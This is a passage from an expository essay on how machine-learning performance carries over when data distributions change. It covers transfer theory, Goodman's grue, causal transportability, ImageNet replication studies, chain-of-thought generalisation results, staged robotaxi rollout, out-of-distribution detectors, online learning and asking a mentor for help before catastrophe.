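In Hanneke and Kpotufe's setting, some sources are informative about the target and others, with large transfer exponents, are nearly useless. A learner that knew which sources were informative could reach any desired accuracy, given enough of them. But the labels are noisy and each source supplies only a few examples, so the useless sources can look just like the informative ones. If there are enough useless sources, they outweigh the informative ones and lead the learner to the wrong rule. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that, without further information, no method can guarantee a better result than the target's own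 examples would allow, however many sources there are. If the target supplies no examples, there may be no useful guarantee.

The learner needs only a ranking of the sources from nearest to farthest from the target, not their exact distances. It starts with the nearest source, adds the others in order, and at each stage discards the rules that do clearly worse than the best rule on the data so far. Any rule that survives every stage is nearly as good as one chosen with full knowledge of the sources. When an environment drifts slowly, the learner might rank the data from newest to oldest.

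Pooling can still work well in some cases. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that pooling all the sources is close to the best any method can do when labels have little noise and the best rule is the same everywhere. More sources also help if the learner can assume that at most a fixed share of them, such as half, are far from the target. Both the ranking and the limit on the share are judgements about similarity that the learner must supply in addition to the data.

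### Why similarity needs more than data

The forecast for the ninth company assumes that the companies are exchangeable, so the hierarchical model still makes the original assumption, but about barrels instead of balls. A tester could study how whole factories vary, but would then have to assume that the next factory resembles the others. At some level of the hierarchy, a person has to judge that the new case is similar to the old ones in the ways that matter for the forecast.

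The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that observations alone cannot supply this judgement of similarity. He called an object *grue* if it is green and has been examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and has not been examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. We expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green if we project the first pattern, but blue if we project the second.

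The same trick works on the barrels. A ball is *whed* if it comes from the first barrel and is white, or comes from any other barrel and is red. Of the thousand balls the tester drew from the first barrel, 970 were white, and the same 970 were whed. Expecting 97 percent of the second barrel to be whed means expecting 97 percent of it to be red. Nobody would make that prediction, but the thousand draws fit it as well as they fit the prediction that 97 percent will be white.

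One could object that "whed" is an artificial word because its definition mentions a particular barrel. Goodman replied to the same objection to "grue" that this depends on which words we start with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need to mention the date to define "green". He proposed that we project the words that people have often used in successful predictions, which he called *entrenched*. This explains why we prefer "white" to "whed", but it helps less when both descriptions are ordinary. A hospital in Ohio may be like one in North Carolina in having an American emergency department but unlike it in being a community hospital, and both descriptions are entrenched.

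John Norton, a philosopher of science, thinks it is a mistake to look for a general rule. In his *material theory of induction*, which he first set out in 2003, a fact about the particular subject justifies an inference. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, we can infer that all bismuth does, because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same melting point. But if a few samples of wax melt at 91°C, we cannot infer that all wax does, even though the inference has the same form, because "wax" covers many different mixtures.

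On this view, a tester who wants to know about the second barrel should find out how the factory works. If its engineers recalibrate the machine before filling each barrel, that fact supports the inference from one barrel to the next, and a bigger sample from the first barrel can't replace it. Critics object that people learned the facts about machines and elements by induction too, so each justification needs another. Norton replies that these facts support one another, like the stones of an arch, and that the search for a first one is misguided. Whether or not this solves the philosophical problem, testers can use the view in practice, because they can find out how a factory calibrates its machine.

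### The extrapolator's circle

Checking that a new environment is similar can seem to require already knowing what we wanted to learn about it. To learn from rats whether a substance causes cancer in humans, toxicologists need to know that rats and humans are alike in the relevant ways. If finding that out requires knowing how the substance acts in humans, the rat study is unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the *extrapolator's circle* in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

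Steel answers that a comparison can be partial. Aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce, readily causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice. Researchers have found that, in animals, liver enzymes convert it into a reactive compound, other enzymes neutralise some of that compound, and the rest damages DNA. To decide whether rats or mice are the better guide to humans, researchers can concentrate on the steps where species are likely to differ. They can also look at a late step, such as the damage to DNA, because any earlier difference that matters should show up there. Evidence about those steps in humans led Steel to judge the rat the better guide, without an experiment that gave people cancer.

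This *comparative process tracing* avoids the circle only if researchers know the mechanism well and have some idea of where it might vary. That knowledge comes from earlier studies of other substances and species, so the method works best in fields that already have many such comparisons. It is also better for establishing that an effect exists than for estimating its size.

A hospital could use the same approach before installing a sepsis predictor. The first Epic model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A hospital that knew this could check how early its own doctors order antibiotics, which takes much less work than labelling thousands of sepsis cases. If the timing differed greatly from that at the hospitals that supplied the training data, the model might be less accurate there, though the check would not show by how much.

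### Transport formulas

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a mathematical theory of when a causal finding carries over from one population to another, which they call *transportability*. The theory starts with a diagram of which variables affect which others and where the two populations may differ.

Suppose researchers test a drug in one city and want to know how well it would work in another, where people are older. The diagram has three variables: treatment $X$, recovery $Y$ and age $Z$. Treatment and age each have an arrow to recovery. A square marked $S$ has an arrow to age, which means that the cities may differ in how old people are. No square has an arrow to recovery, which means the researchers assume that people of the same age respond to the drug in the same way in both cities.

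Write $P$ for probabilities in the first city and $P^*$ for those in the second. The expression $do(x)$ means that researchers assign the treatment, as they do in an experiment, and do not simply observe who takes it. The diagram then implies

$$P^*(y\mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y\mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z).$$

The first factor comes from the experiment, and we can calculate the second from the ages of people in the new city alone. If the drug cures 80 percent of younger patients and 40 percent of older ones, it cures 70 percent of patients in the first city, where three quarters are younger. If only a quarter are younger in the new city, the formula predicts that it will cure 50 percent there.

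The formula is a form of importance weighting, but the diagram determines whether weighting is right. Suppose the two cities have the same mix of ages, and $Z$ is instead how well people speak a second language. Younger people speak it better, the second city teaches it less, and language skill has no effect on recovery. Language skill is still associated with recovery in the first city, because both depend on age. Weighting the results by language skill would therefore lower the forecast for the second city, although the true cure rate is the same in both. The correct formula for this diagram uses the first city's result unchanged.

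If a square points to recovery, patients of the same age may respond differently in the two cities, so the first city's experiment does not determine the drug's effect in the second. Bareinboim and Pearl have published an algorithm that decides, for any diagram of this kind, whether a formula exists, and produces one if it does.

The result depends on the diagram being correct, and the strongest assumptions in the diagram are made by leaving squares out. We can forecast 50 percent for the second city only if there is no square at recovery. Data from the first city can't show whether a square belongs there, no matter how many patients we observe. But a pharmacologist might know that the drug acts on a process that works the same way in everyone, or doctors could treat a small group in the second city and compare their recovery with the forecast.

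## How well AI performance on one test has predicted performance on another

Developers rarely know enough about photographs or long texts to draw a causal diagram of them. But they can run many models on two tests and see how well the scores on one predict the scores on the other. The earliest large studies of this kind date from 2019 to 2021 and tested image classifiers that are now obsolete. The studies are still useful because the researchers knew what data most of the models were trained on, which outsiders rarely know for today's models.

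### Rebuilding ImageNet in 2019

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that was the main test for image classifiers in the 2010s. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set by following the original procedure (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They collected pictures from the photo site Flickr, uploaded in about the same years as the originals, and paid online workers to pick out those that fitted each label. If the old and new pictures had been i.i.d. draws from one distribution, a model's two scores would have differed by about a percentage point at most, but typical models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new set.

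Newer models lost slightly less accuracy on the new test set than older ones did. Each point of improvement on the old set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the order of the models hardly changed. These results are evidence against overfitting to the old test set as the explanation for the drop. Developers had compared designs on that set for almost a decade, and picking the best of many scores overstates accuracy. If this had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came from the most rounds of picking. Overfitting may still have played some part, since a loss that was the same for every model would also fit these results.

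It is more likely that the new pictures were harder. Recht and colleagues recorded the share of workers who judged that each picture matched its label, then built three versions of the new test from the same pool of pictures. In the version with an average share of 73 percent, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test. When the average share was 85 percent, accuracy was 3.2 points lower, and when it was 93 percent, accuracy was 2.1 points higher.

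The main result used the 73 percent version because its average was close to the original pictures' 71 percent. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in this matching. Each picture's share came from only about ten workers, so it was partly luck. The original pictures had already been selected for clarity, but the new candidates had not. A high share was therefore more likely to be luck for a new picture, just as a batting average of .400 after 45 at-bats is usually luck. When 40 workers looked at each picture, the average share was 85 percent for the old set and 81 percent for the new one. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that this small selection error, made in a careful replication, explains all but 3.6 of the 11.7 lost points.

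### How scores can fall while the ranking holds

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. Each picture has a difficulty $\tau$, and each classifier has a skill $s$. The chance of a correct answer is $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If the difficulties in a test follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the classifier's accuracy is

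$$a = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

On the scale $z = \Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $a$ is accuracy, a classifier's score on one test is a linear function of its score on the other. If the new pictures are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier's $z$ falls by the same amount. A fall of 0.34 comes close to the real results for classifiers of very different quality.

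| Classifier | Old test | New test | Old test with $z$ lowered by 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 72.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 23.5% |

PNASNet dropped from first place to third, and the other three kept their exact places.

In this model, the ranking of classifiers cannot change from one test to another, because they differ only in a single skill. Real classifiers can differ in more ways. If one relies mainly on shapes and another on textures, a test full of unusual textures may reverse their order. Recht and colleagues present the model as an illustration and do not claim it is the true explanation.

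The ranking can also depend on the kind of score. Developers often compare language models by *perplexity*, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the right answers. Suppose one model is always 99 percent confident and is right 99 percent of the time on the source, while another is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time. On the target, their accuracies fall to 92 and 88 percent. The first model is still more accurate, but its perplexity is now higher than the second's, because confident errors raise perplexity sharply. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, followed a small model through training and found that when less accurate versions had lower perplexity, distribution shift was a major reason.

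### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same straight line across many other changes of distribution. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large networks, and compared each model's accuracy on new source cases with its accuracy on a target. They measured the fit by $R^2$, the share of the variation in target scores that the line accounts for.

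$R^2$ was 0.996 on the rebuilt ImageNet, 0.990 on small pictures with artificial fog, and 0.984 on satellite images from later years than the training images. The satellite score was each model's accuracy on the region of the world where it did worst. Training a model longer or on more source data changed its accuracy on both tests, but the model stayed on the same line.

A bound based on distance can make target accuracy predictable only by keeping it close to source accuracy. Miller and colleagues found target accuracies that were far below source accuracies but still highly predictable. To use the line relating the two accuracies, a tester needs labelled target cases and several other models' scores on them. The tester can then predict a new model's target score from its ordinary test score by assuming that the new model resembles the others, instead of making an assumption about the barrels.

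The fit was much worse in some cases. One task was to detect tumours in tissue images. Models with 95 percent accuracy on images from the training hospitals scored between about 50 percent, which is chance, and 95 percent on images from a new hospital, where the staining and imaging looked different. For wildlife photographs from new cameras, $R^2$ was only 0.536 among models trained from scratch. For pictures with a simple kind of random noise, $R^2$ was 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise varied in the same directions as the pictures.

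Miller and colleagues suggest a reason why performance on one test usually predicts performance on another. If inputs have many dimensions and the environment changes in a random direction, the change will probably affect all simple classifiers in nearly the same way. Their proof covers only an idealised case with two classes, each with a bell-shaped distribution. The argument fails if someone who knows the classifiers chooses the direction of the change, or if some classifiers have learned from other data that contain information about the change.

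### From one unfamiliar test to another

Developers often report success on one out-of-distribution test as a sign that a model will cope with unfamiliar data in general. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) checked whether that inference is sound. They fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, as "a man is making music" follows from "a man is playing a guitar". They trained the models on up to 128 examples from one collection of sentence pairs, then tested them on seven other collections.

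After training on the SNLI dataset, the largest models of the two families had almost the same accuracy on new SNLI cases, but their results on other tests differed widely.

| Test collection | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (source) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

Guessing would score 50 percent on each test. A developer who had tested models only on SciTail would have chosen OPT, which did no better than chance on PAWS.

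Scores on two unfamiliar tests can rise together simply because a model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues saved versions of each model at many points during fine-tuning. For each unfamiliar test $d$, they fitted a curve $f^d$ that predicts the score on that test from the ordinary score. The residual for version $t$ is how far the actual score departs from this prediction:

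$$e_t^d = s_t^d - f^d(s_t).$$

If the ordinary score predicts 70 percent on a test and the model gets 75, the residual is 5 points. The *partial correlation* between two tests is the correlation between their residuals. It is positive if versions that do better than predicted on one test also tend to do so on the other.

Partial correlations were strongly positive for some pairs of tests and negative for others, and the sign for a given pair could change from one model to another. Larger models' results were no more consistent than smaller models'. So doing better than expected on one unfamiliar test did not reliably predict doing better than expected on another.

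This does not contradict the straight lines Miller and colleagues found. A partial correlation uses only the residuals, however small they are. If the ordinary score predicts the others almost perfectly, the residuals are mostly sampling noise and their correlation hardly matters. The study also covers only one kind of language task, and its models are small by current standards.

### Choosing the hard cases

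*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that answer questions about images, including GPT-4o and a version of Gemini. The questions were simple, such as whether a street scene contains a bicycle. The models were right 85 to 93 percent of the time on ordinary cases, but only 58 to 69 percent of the time on the hard out-of-distribution cases, where guessing would score 50 percent. Most of the models often missed objects that were there.

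The models' ranking also changed. InternVL2.5 was third on ordinary cases and last on hard ones, while Qwen2.5-VL rose from seventh to first. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.13, where 1 means the same order and values near 0 mean the lists are unrelated. This estimate is imprecise because there were only ten models and their scores on ordinary cases were similar, but it is far from the near-perfect agreement on ImageNet.

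How Lin and colleagues chose the hard cases probably explains part of both results. Two other networks, CLIP and BLIP-2, scored how well each object's name matched its image. A case counted as hard if both networks gave the right name a low score or ranked another name above it. Such cases are often small objects at the edge of a scene, or familiar objects in unusual forms. Miller and colleagues expect scores to stop following the line in situations close to this one, because networks related to the tested ones helped choose the cases. One of the ten models, LLaVA-NeXT, uses a version of CLIP to process images. The low scores therefore show how the models performed on cases selected to be hard, and give little indication of how often a user would encounter such cases.

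### New combinations of familiar steps

A task can also be unfamiliar to a language model because it combines familiar steps in a new way. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this reasoning carries over to unfamiliar cases. The researchers trained small models from scratch so that they would know everything in the training data. The tasks transformed short strings of letters. One operation moved each letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moved the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA.

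They changed the tasks in three respects:

- **Task:** The models were always right on familiar combinations of the two operations. After training on three of the four possible two-step combinations, they were right on the fourth 0.01 percent of the time.
- **Length:** Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often because they added or dropped letters to get back to four. Models trained on one number of steps failed on other numbers.
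- **Format:** Adding, deleting or replacing symbols in the request made errors more common, and adding them did the most harm.

Fine-tuning on very few examples of the missing combination quickly fixed the failure on new combinations. Zhao, Tan and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is fragile even under moderate shifts and mostly reproduces patterns from the training data.

Some of the failures were unavoidable. In the most extreme tests, the model had never seen one of the operations, so nothing in its data showed what that operation's symbol meant. The result on the fourth combination is more informative, because the model had seen both operations in both positions. But it had trained on only three combinations, and a model can learn those as three separate tasks without learning that they share parts.

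Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to support conclusions about reasoning models. Goedecke also argues that the string tasks require only a fixed procedure, whereas reasoning means choosing between approaches and abandoning the ones that fail. Goedecke adds that people also reason worse outside their own fields, and that the study did not compare the models with people. The objection about size is now weaker, because Zhao, Tan and colleagues report similar trends in models with up to 3 billion parameters and in fine-tuned public models with 8 and 14 billion. The objection about fixed procedures still applies, because their tasks leave no room for a change of approach.

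Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, prove that a model can succeed at a combination of steps it has never seen if it has learned each step well. A chain that ends in a wrong answer must have left the correct path at some step, so if each of ten steps goes wrong in 0.1 percent of the situations on that path, the answer is wrong at most 1 percent of the time. The bound holds only if the training steps come from the same distribution as the steps in the new task. Otherwise, it grows with the difference at every step. In their experiments, models that wrote out steps could handle longer and new combinations, especially if they kept track of the current state, while models that answered directly could not.

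A test can also overstate how well models handle new combinations. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained models on sequences of operations such as sorting letters and keeping only the vowels. Models that answered directly succeeded mainly on new sequences that had the same overall effect as a familiar one. For example, sorting and then keeping the vowels gives the same result as keeping the vowels and then sorting. When Pruthi and colleagues removed such equivalents, accuracy fell almost to zero. Models that wrote out their steps were also less accurate on sequences with operations in positions or pairs that were rarer in training.

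The evidence on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, is mixed. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that after this training, models often scored above 69 percent on separate mathematical skills but mostly failed on problems that combined two of them. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on new combinations of string operations. *Select and Improve* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In its experiments, reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if earlier training had included some two-part examples. Without those examples it brought no improvement, even though the model had all the separate skills.

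The string experiments are evidence that a perfect score on familiar combinations does not by itself show that a model has learned the parts separately. None of the results above predicts how frontier models will perform. Those models are trained on vastly more combinations, and outsiders don't know which ones, so they can't tell how far a new task is from the training data. METR's time horizons also show that current models can carry out some long sequences of steps.

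### Transfer or a larger source

Developers *pretrain* large models on enormous collections of text or images before adapting them to particular tasks. Pretrained models often do well on tests that were out-of-distribution for earlier models. They may have learned something in pretraining that carries over to new environments, or the collection may have included cases like those in the test, which would make the target part of the source.

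Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy on both source and target. For satellite images, the pretrained models stayed on the same line relating source accuracy to target accuracy as the other models. For wildlife photographs they followed a different line, possibly because ImageNet contains more varied camera angles than the wildlife training set. If so, pretraining helped with new cameras because its data already included similar views.

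In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, does well on tests because its training data contains near-copies of the test images. They deleted training images that closely resembled the test images, until the remaining ones were no more similar to the tests than ImageNet's training images are, and then retrained CLIP. Its accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so near-copies could not explain most of its success.

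In their later study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed whole styles from the training data, training CLIP on natural photographs alone and testing it on drawings, paintings and other renditions. It did much worse than versions trained on data that included renditions, and they concluded that examples of the target style explain a large part of CLIP's success. The two results are compatible because a model that benefits greatly from having seen many sketches may still not need a near-copy of a particular sketch of a dog.

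Someone who only wants to use a model on sketches hardly needs to know whether it does well because its training data included sketches, since adding them is a good way to improve it. The reason matters when predicting performance in an environment that nobody has sampled yet. Success that came from coverage is much weaker evidence about styles missing from the training data than about styles in it. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a language model's success came from coverage. Boglioni and colleagues looked for signs that their models had seen the test collections during pretraining, and in most cases the checks were inconclusive.

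### The same tasks in a different setup

A score can change a great deal even when the test cases stay the same. Lin and colleagues repeated their questions with an added instruction to analyse the image step by step. GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary cases fell from 92 to 78 percent, while Gemini's accuracy on hard cases rose from 64 to 73 percent. The instruction is part of the system under test, so adding it is like changing the colour of some balls in the barrel example while keeping the same balls.

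A larger, more recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI systems must work out how to act in unfamiliar interactive environments. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent, using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. In the standard setup it scored 70.3 percent, according to the test's organisers, ARC Prize (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, November 2026). The model can solve the tasks, but its score depended on the surrounding software.

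The setup also affects comparisons between models. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent in the standard setup. That put it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in the same setup, although Astra had the highest score overall. A company that runs either model in its own software has a third setup, and the published scores do not show which model would do better there. The company can find out by running both models on a sample of its own tasks.

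## Ways to regain a guarantee after the environment changes

A company that tests two models on its own tasks is following Bernoulli's advice to make new observations when the contents of the urn change. The same guarantee applies to draws from the changed urn as to draws from the original. But making those new draws can mean letting an unproven system treat patients or drive passengers.

### Releasing a system in stages

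Developers can limit this risk by releasing a system to a few users first and adding more if nothing goes wrong. Waymo did so in November 2025, when its driverless taxis began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco Bay Area* reports that only some riders could take freeway trips at first, and that Waymo was still testing freeway driving in other cities. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Waymo expected new problems on freeways. Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said that "the edge cases are different" there, and an engineering director mentioned more severe collisions and differences in construction and police activity.

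Each stage is a new sample, so the rule of three applies afresh. After a stage of $n$ cases without a failure, a next stage of $10n$ cases could still produce up to about

$$10n \times \frac{3}{n} = 30$$

failures, however large $n$ is. Making each stage only twice as large as the last reduces this to 6, but full release then takes more stages. A developer who stops at the first failure pays for only one, provided that someone notices it promptly. One misfiled email is a small price for the information, but one fatal crash is not.

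Serious failures also tend to be rare. US drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) describes a Waymo study of 271 million driverless miles, only 8.6 million of them in Atlanta. Even if some kind of crash never happened in those Atlanta miles, they would show, with the same confidence, only that it happens there less than about once per 2.9 million miles.

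Miles driven in one city are evidence about another to the extent that the cities are alike. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study in which Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin. The institute warned that the Austin sample was small. Waymo's own study compared its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, because its cars seldom drove anywhere else. The 271 million miles in that study were therefore weak evidence about freeways.

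The first users often differ from later ones. Waymo's riders could choose in its app whether they wanted freeway trips, and people who volunteer for a new service may travel at different times or to different places than other riders. A developer can avoid this difference by choosing the first cases at random. But a small stage can't reveal a failure that occurs only at full scale, like the backlog of requests during the San Francisco blackout.

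### Detecting unfamiliar cases

A system could also detect unfamiliar inputs, such as green balls, and hand them to a person. An *out-of-distribution detector* gives each input $x$ a score $S(x)$ and treats the input as familiar if the score is at least a threshold $\lambda$. The simplest score for a classifier is the highest probability it gives to any label. Other scores measure how far the input's internal features in the network are from those of the training examples.

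Suppose that a share $a$ of the cases in use are of new kinds and the rest come from the source distribution. If the detector misses a share $m$ of the new kinds, and a person deals correctly with everything it flags, the failure rate is at most

$$R_P(f) + a\,m.$$

With 1 percent of cases new and a fifth of those missed, the new cases add at most 0.2 percentage points.

The developer can measure false alarms on source cases, but can't measure $m$ without samples of the new kinds. False alarms are also a problem when new cases are rare. A detector that accepts 95 percent of familiar cases will flag about 50,000 in every million. If one case in a thousand is new and the detector catches 80 percent of those, fewer than 2 percent of its alarms are correct, for the same reason that most positive tests for a rare illness are false.

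In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends a 2022 paper, Fang, Li and colleagues study when a learner trained only on familiar cases can become good at detecting unfamiliar ones. They require the learner's error to approach the lowest error achievable by any rule available to it, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. No method can do this for all possible pairs, because some pairs overlap. If hospital records of a new disease sometimes look just like records of an old one, the best threshold for flagging a record depends on the new disease, which the learner has never seen. They also prove that learning can be impossible even without overlap. It is possible in some narrower settings, for example when new images clearly differ from familiar ones in both subject and style. They conclude that we should not expect one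 detector to work everywhere.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider the case where every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance from every familiar one. The detector can then accept whatever lies within that distance of a training example and flag everything else. This way it never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows.

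For instance, suppose familiar inputs are numbers between 0 and 10, and unfamiliar ones are more than 1 away from all of them. Ten training examples, one in each stretch of length 1, are enough to eliminate false alarms. If each input consists of ten such numbers, there are ten billion combinations of stretches to cover. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is learnable if the two kinds of input never overlap and the density of either distribution varies smoothly. A lack of overlap is not enough without some such assumption, because an unfamiliar input could lie arbitrarily close to a familiar one.

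These are worst-case results, and detectors often do reasonably well on standard tests. Researchers had commonly assumed that a more accurate classifier would also be a better detector. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, checked this with 56 versions of one network design, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. They combined these versions with 21 detectors and tested them on eight collections of unfamiliar pictures.

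Detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the standard version, which classifies 76 percent of pictures correctly, and declined slightly beyond it. Across all the versions, the rank correlation between accuracy and detection was only 0.04. Krumpl and colleagues found that some training methods that raise accuracy also push the network's features closer together, so that familiar and unfamiliar pictures overlap more. ResNet-50 is an old design, but a developer who replaces a classifier with a more accurate one should still test the detector again.

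The type of detector mattered too. One that used the classifier's highest probability had an AUC of 0.91 for telling unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones that the classifier got right, but only 0.68 when the classifier got the familiar ones wrong. This detector has trouble telling a difficult picture of a dog from a picture of something new. A detector called GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers of the network, had an AUC of 0.90 in both comparisons. No detector was best for every version.

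All of these detectors look only at the input, so they cannot reveal a pure concept shift.

### Learning without i.i.d. data

In *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning*, Jessica Taylor compares three settings in which a learner can have a guarantee: uniform convergence, online learning and active learning. Only uniform convergence, where the guarantee holds for all the rules in a set at once, depends on i.i.d. data.

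In *online learning*, the learner answers one case at a time and sees the right answer after each. The cases can come from any process, even an opponent who picks them to cause mistakes. Suppose the learner has $N$ rules for a yes-or-no question, and one of them is always right. The *halving algorithm* answers each case by a majority vote of the remaining rules, then discards every rule that was wrong. Whenever the algorithm makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong, so after $m$ mistakes at most $N/2^m$ rules remain. The perfect rule always survives, so $N/2^m$ is at least 1, and therefore

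$$m \le \log_2 N.$$

For a million rules this is just under 20, so the algorithm makes at most 19 mistakes, however many cases it answers.

The bound limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen. If the remaining rules all agree about routine cases, the algorithm can answer such cases for years without making a mistake or discarding a rule. It can then still make all 19 mistakes the bound allows, and the first may come on the first unusual case. Taylor points out that this could be a pivotal decision.

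The assumption of a perfect rule is also strong. If no rule is perfect, the learner can give each rule a weight and reduce that weight when the rule makes a mistake. Over $T$ cases, a standard method that does this makes on average at most $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$ more mistakes than the best of the $N$ rules. With a million rules and a million cases, this is about 2,600 extra mistakes, or 0.26 percent of the cases.

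An infinite set of rules can remove the guarantee. Suppose the right rule is a temperature cut-off somewhere between 36 and 42°C. An opponent can present a patient at 39°C and declare the learner's answer wrong, whatever it is, because some cut-off is consistent with that. The opponent can then present a patient in the middle of the remaining range, and repeat this forever. The learner regains a bound if the opponent can't choose each case exactly but must draw it from a distribution whose density ratio to some fixed distribution stays below a known limit. This holds even if the opponent picks a new distribution every time.

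In *active learning*, the learner looks for cases on which its candidate rules disagree and asks for the right answers before it has to act. If each question rules out half of the remaining candidates, 20 questions are enough to find the right rule among a million. In the tank story, one labelled photograph of a tank in sunshine would have shown whether to trust the rule for tanks or the rule for clouds.

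Sometimes no question splits the rules well. Taylor gives the example of a set containing one basic rule and many variants that each differ from it on a single case. If the basic rule is right, each question eliminates at most one variant, so a million variants take a million questions. A set of all short computer programs would contain many such variants. Taylor adds in the comments that the learner will either find the right rule or report that it is uncertain, as long as the set contains that rule. Otherwise, the method works very badly.

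Online methods can also repair prediction sets. Gibbs and Candès proposed a way to do this in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Suppose the courier company wants its ranges to miss the actual delivery time 10 percent of the time. It begins with ranges designed for a miss rate of $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and adjusts the setting after every delivery:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(0.1 - \text{err}_t).$$

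Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the range missed and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers the setting by 0.9 percentage points, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.1 percentage points. These adjustments balance when one range in ten misses.

The guarantee follows from adding up the adjustments. The range includes every possible time and cannot miss if the setting falls to 0 or below, and it is empty and must miss if the setting reaches 1. The setting therefore never goes far outside the interval from 0 to 1, so the total of the adjustments stays small. Over 10,000 deliveries, the share of misses must be within about 0.9 percentage points of 10 percent, however the deliveries change.

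*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because it holds only on average over the stream. The misses may all come in one week of snow, when customers most need good forecasts. The company also has to learn each actual delivery time soon after predicting it. This is easy for deliveries, but with medical diagnoses the correct answer is often slow to arrive.

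### Asking for help before an irreversible error

An agent can learn from its mistakes only if it survives them. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) note in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. They study an agent that faces a possible catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, at every step. It can act on its own or ask a mentor, who shows it what to do. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over a whole run is the product of its chances of avoiding it at each step.

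The goal is that, as the number of steps $T$ grows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help shrinks towards zero. It never observes how risky its actions were, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

To learn anything about a new situation, the agent needs the mentor's advice to carry over between similar ones. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in situation $x$, and let $\pi(x)$ be the mentor's action there. Plaut and colleagues assume that for some constant $L$,

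$$|\mu(x,\pi(x)) - \mu(x,\pi(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

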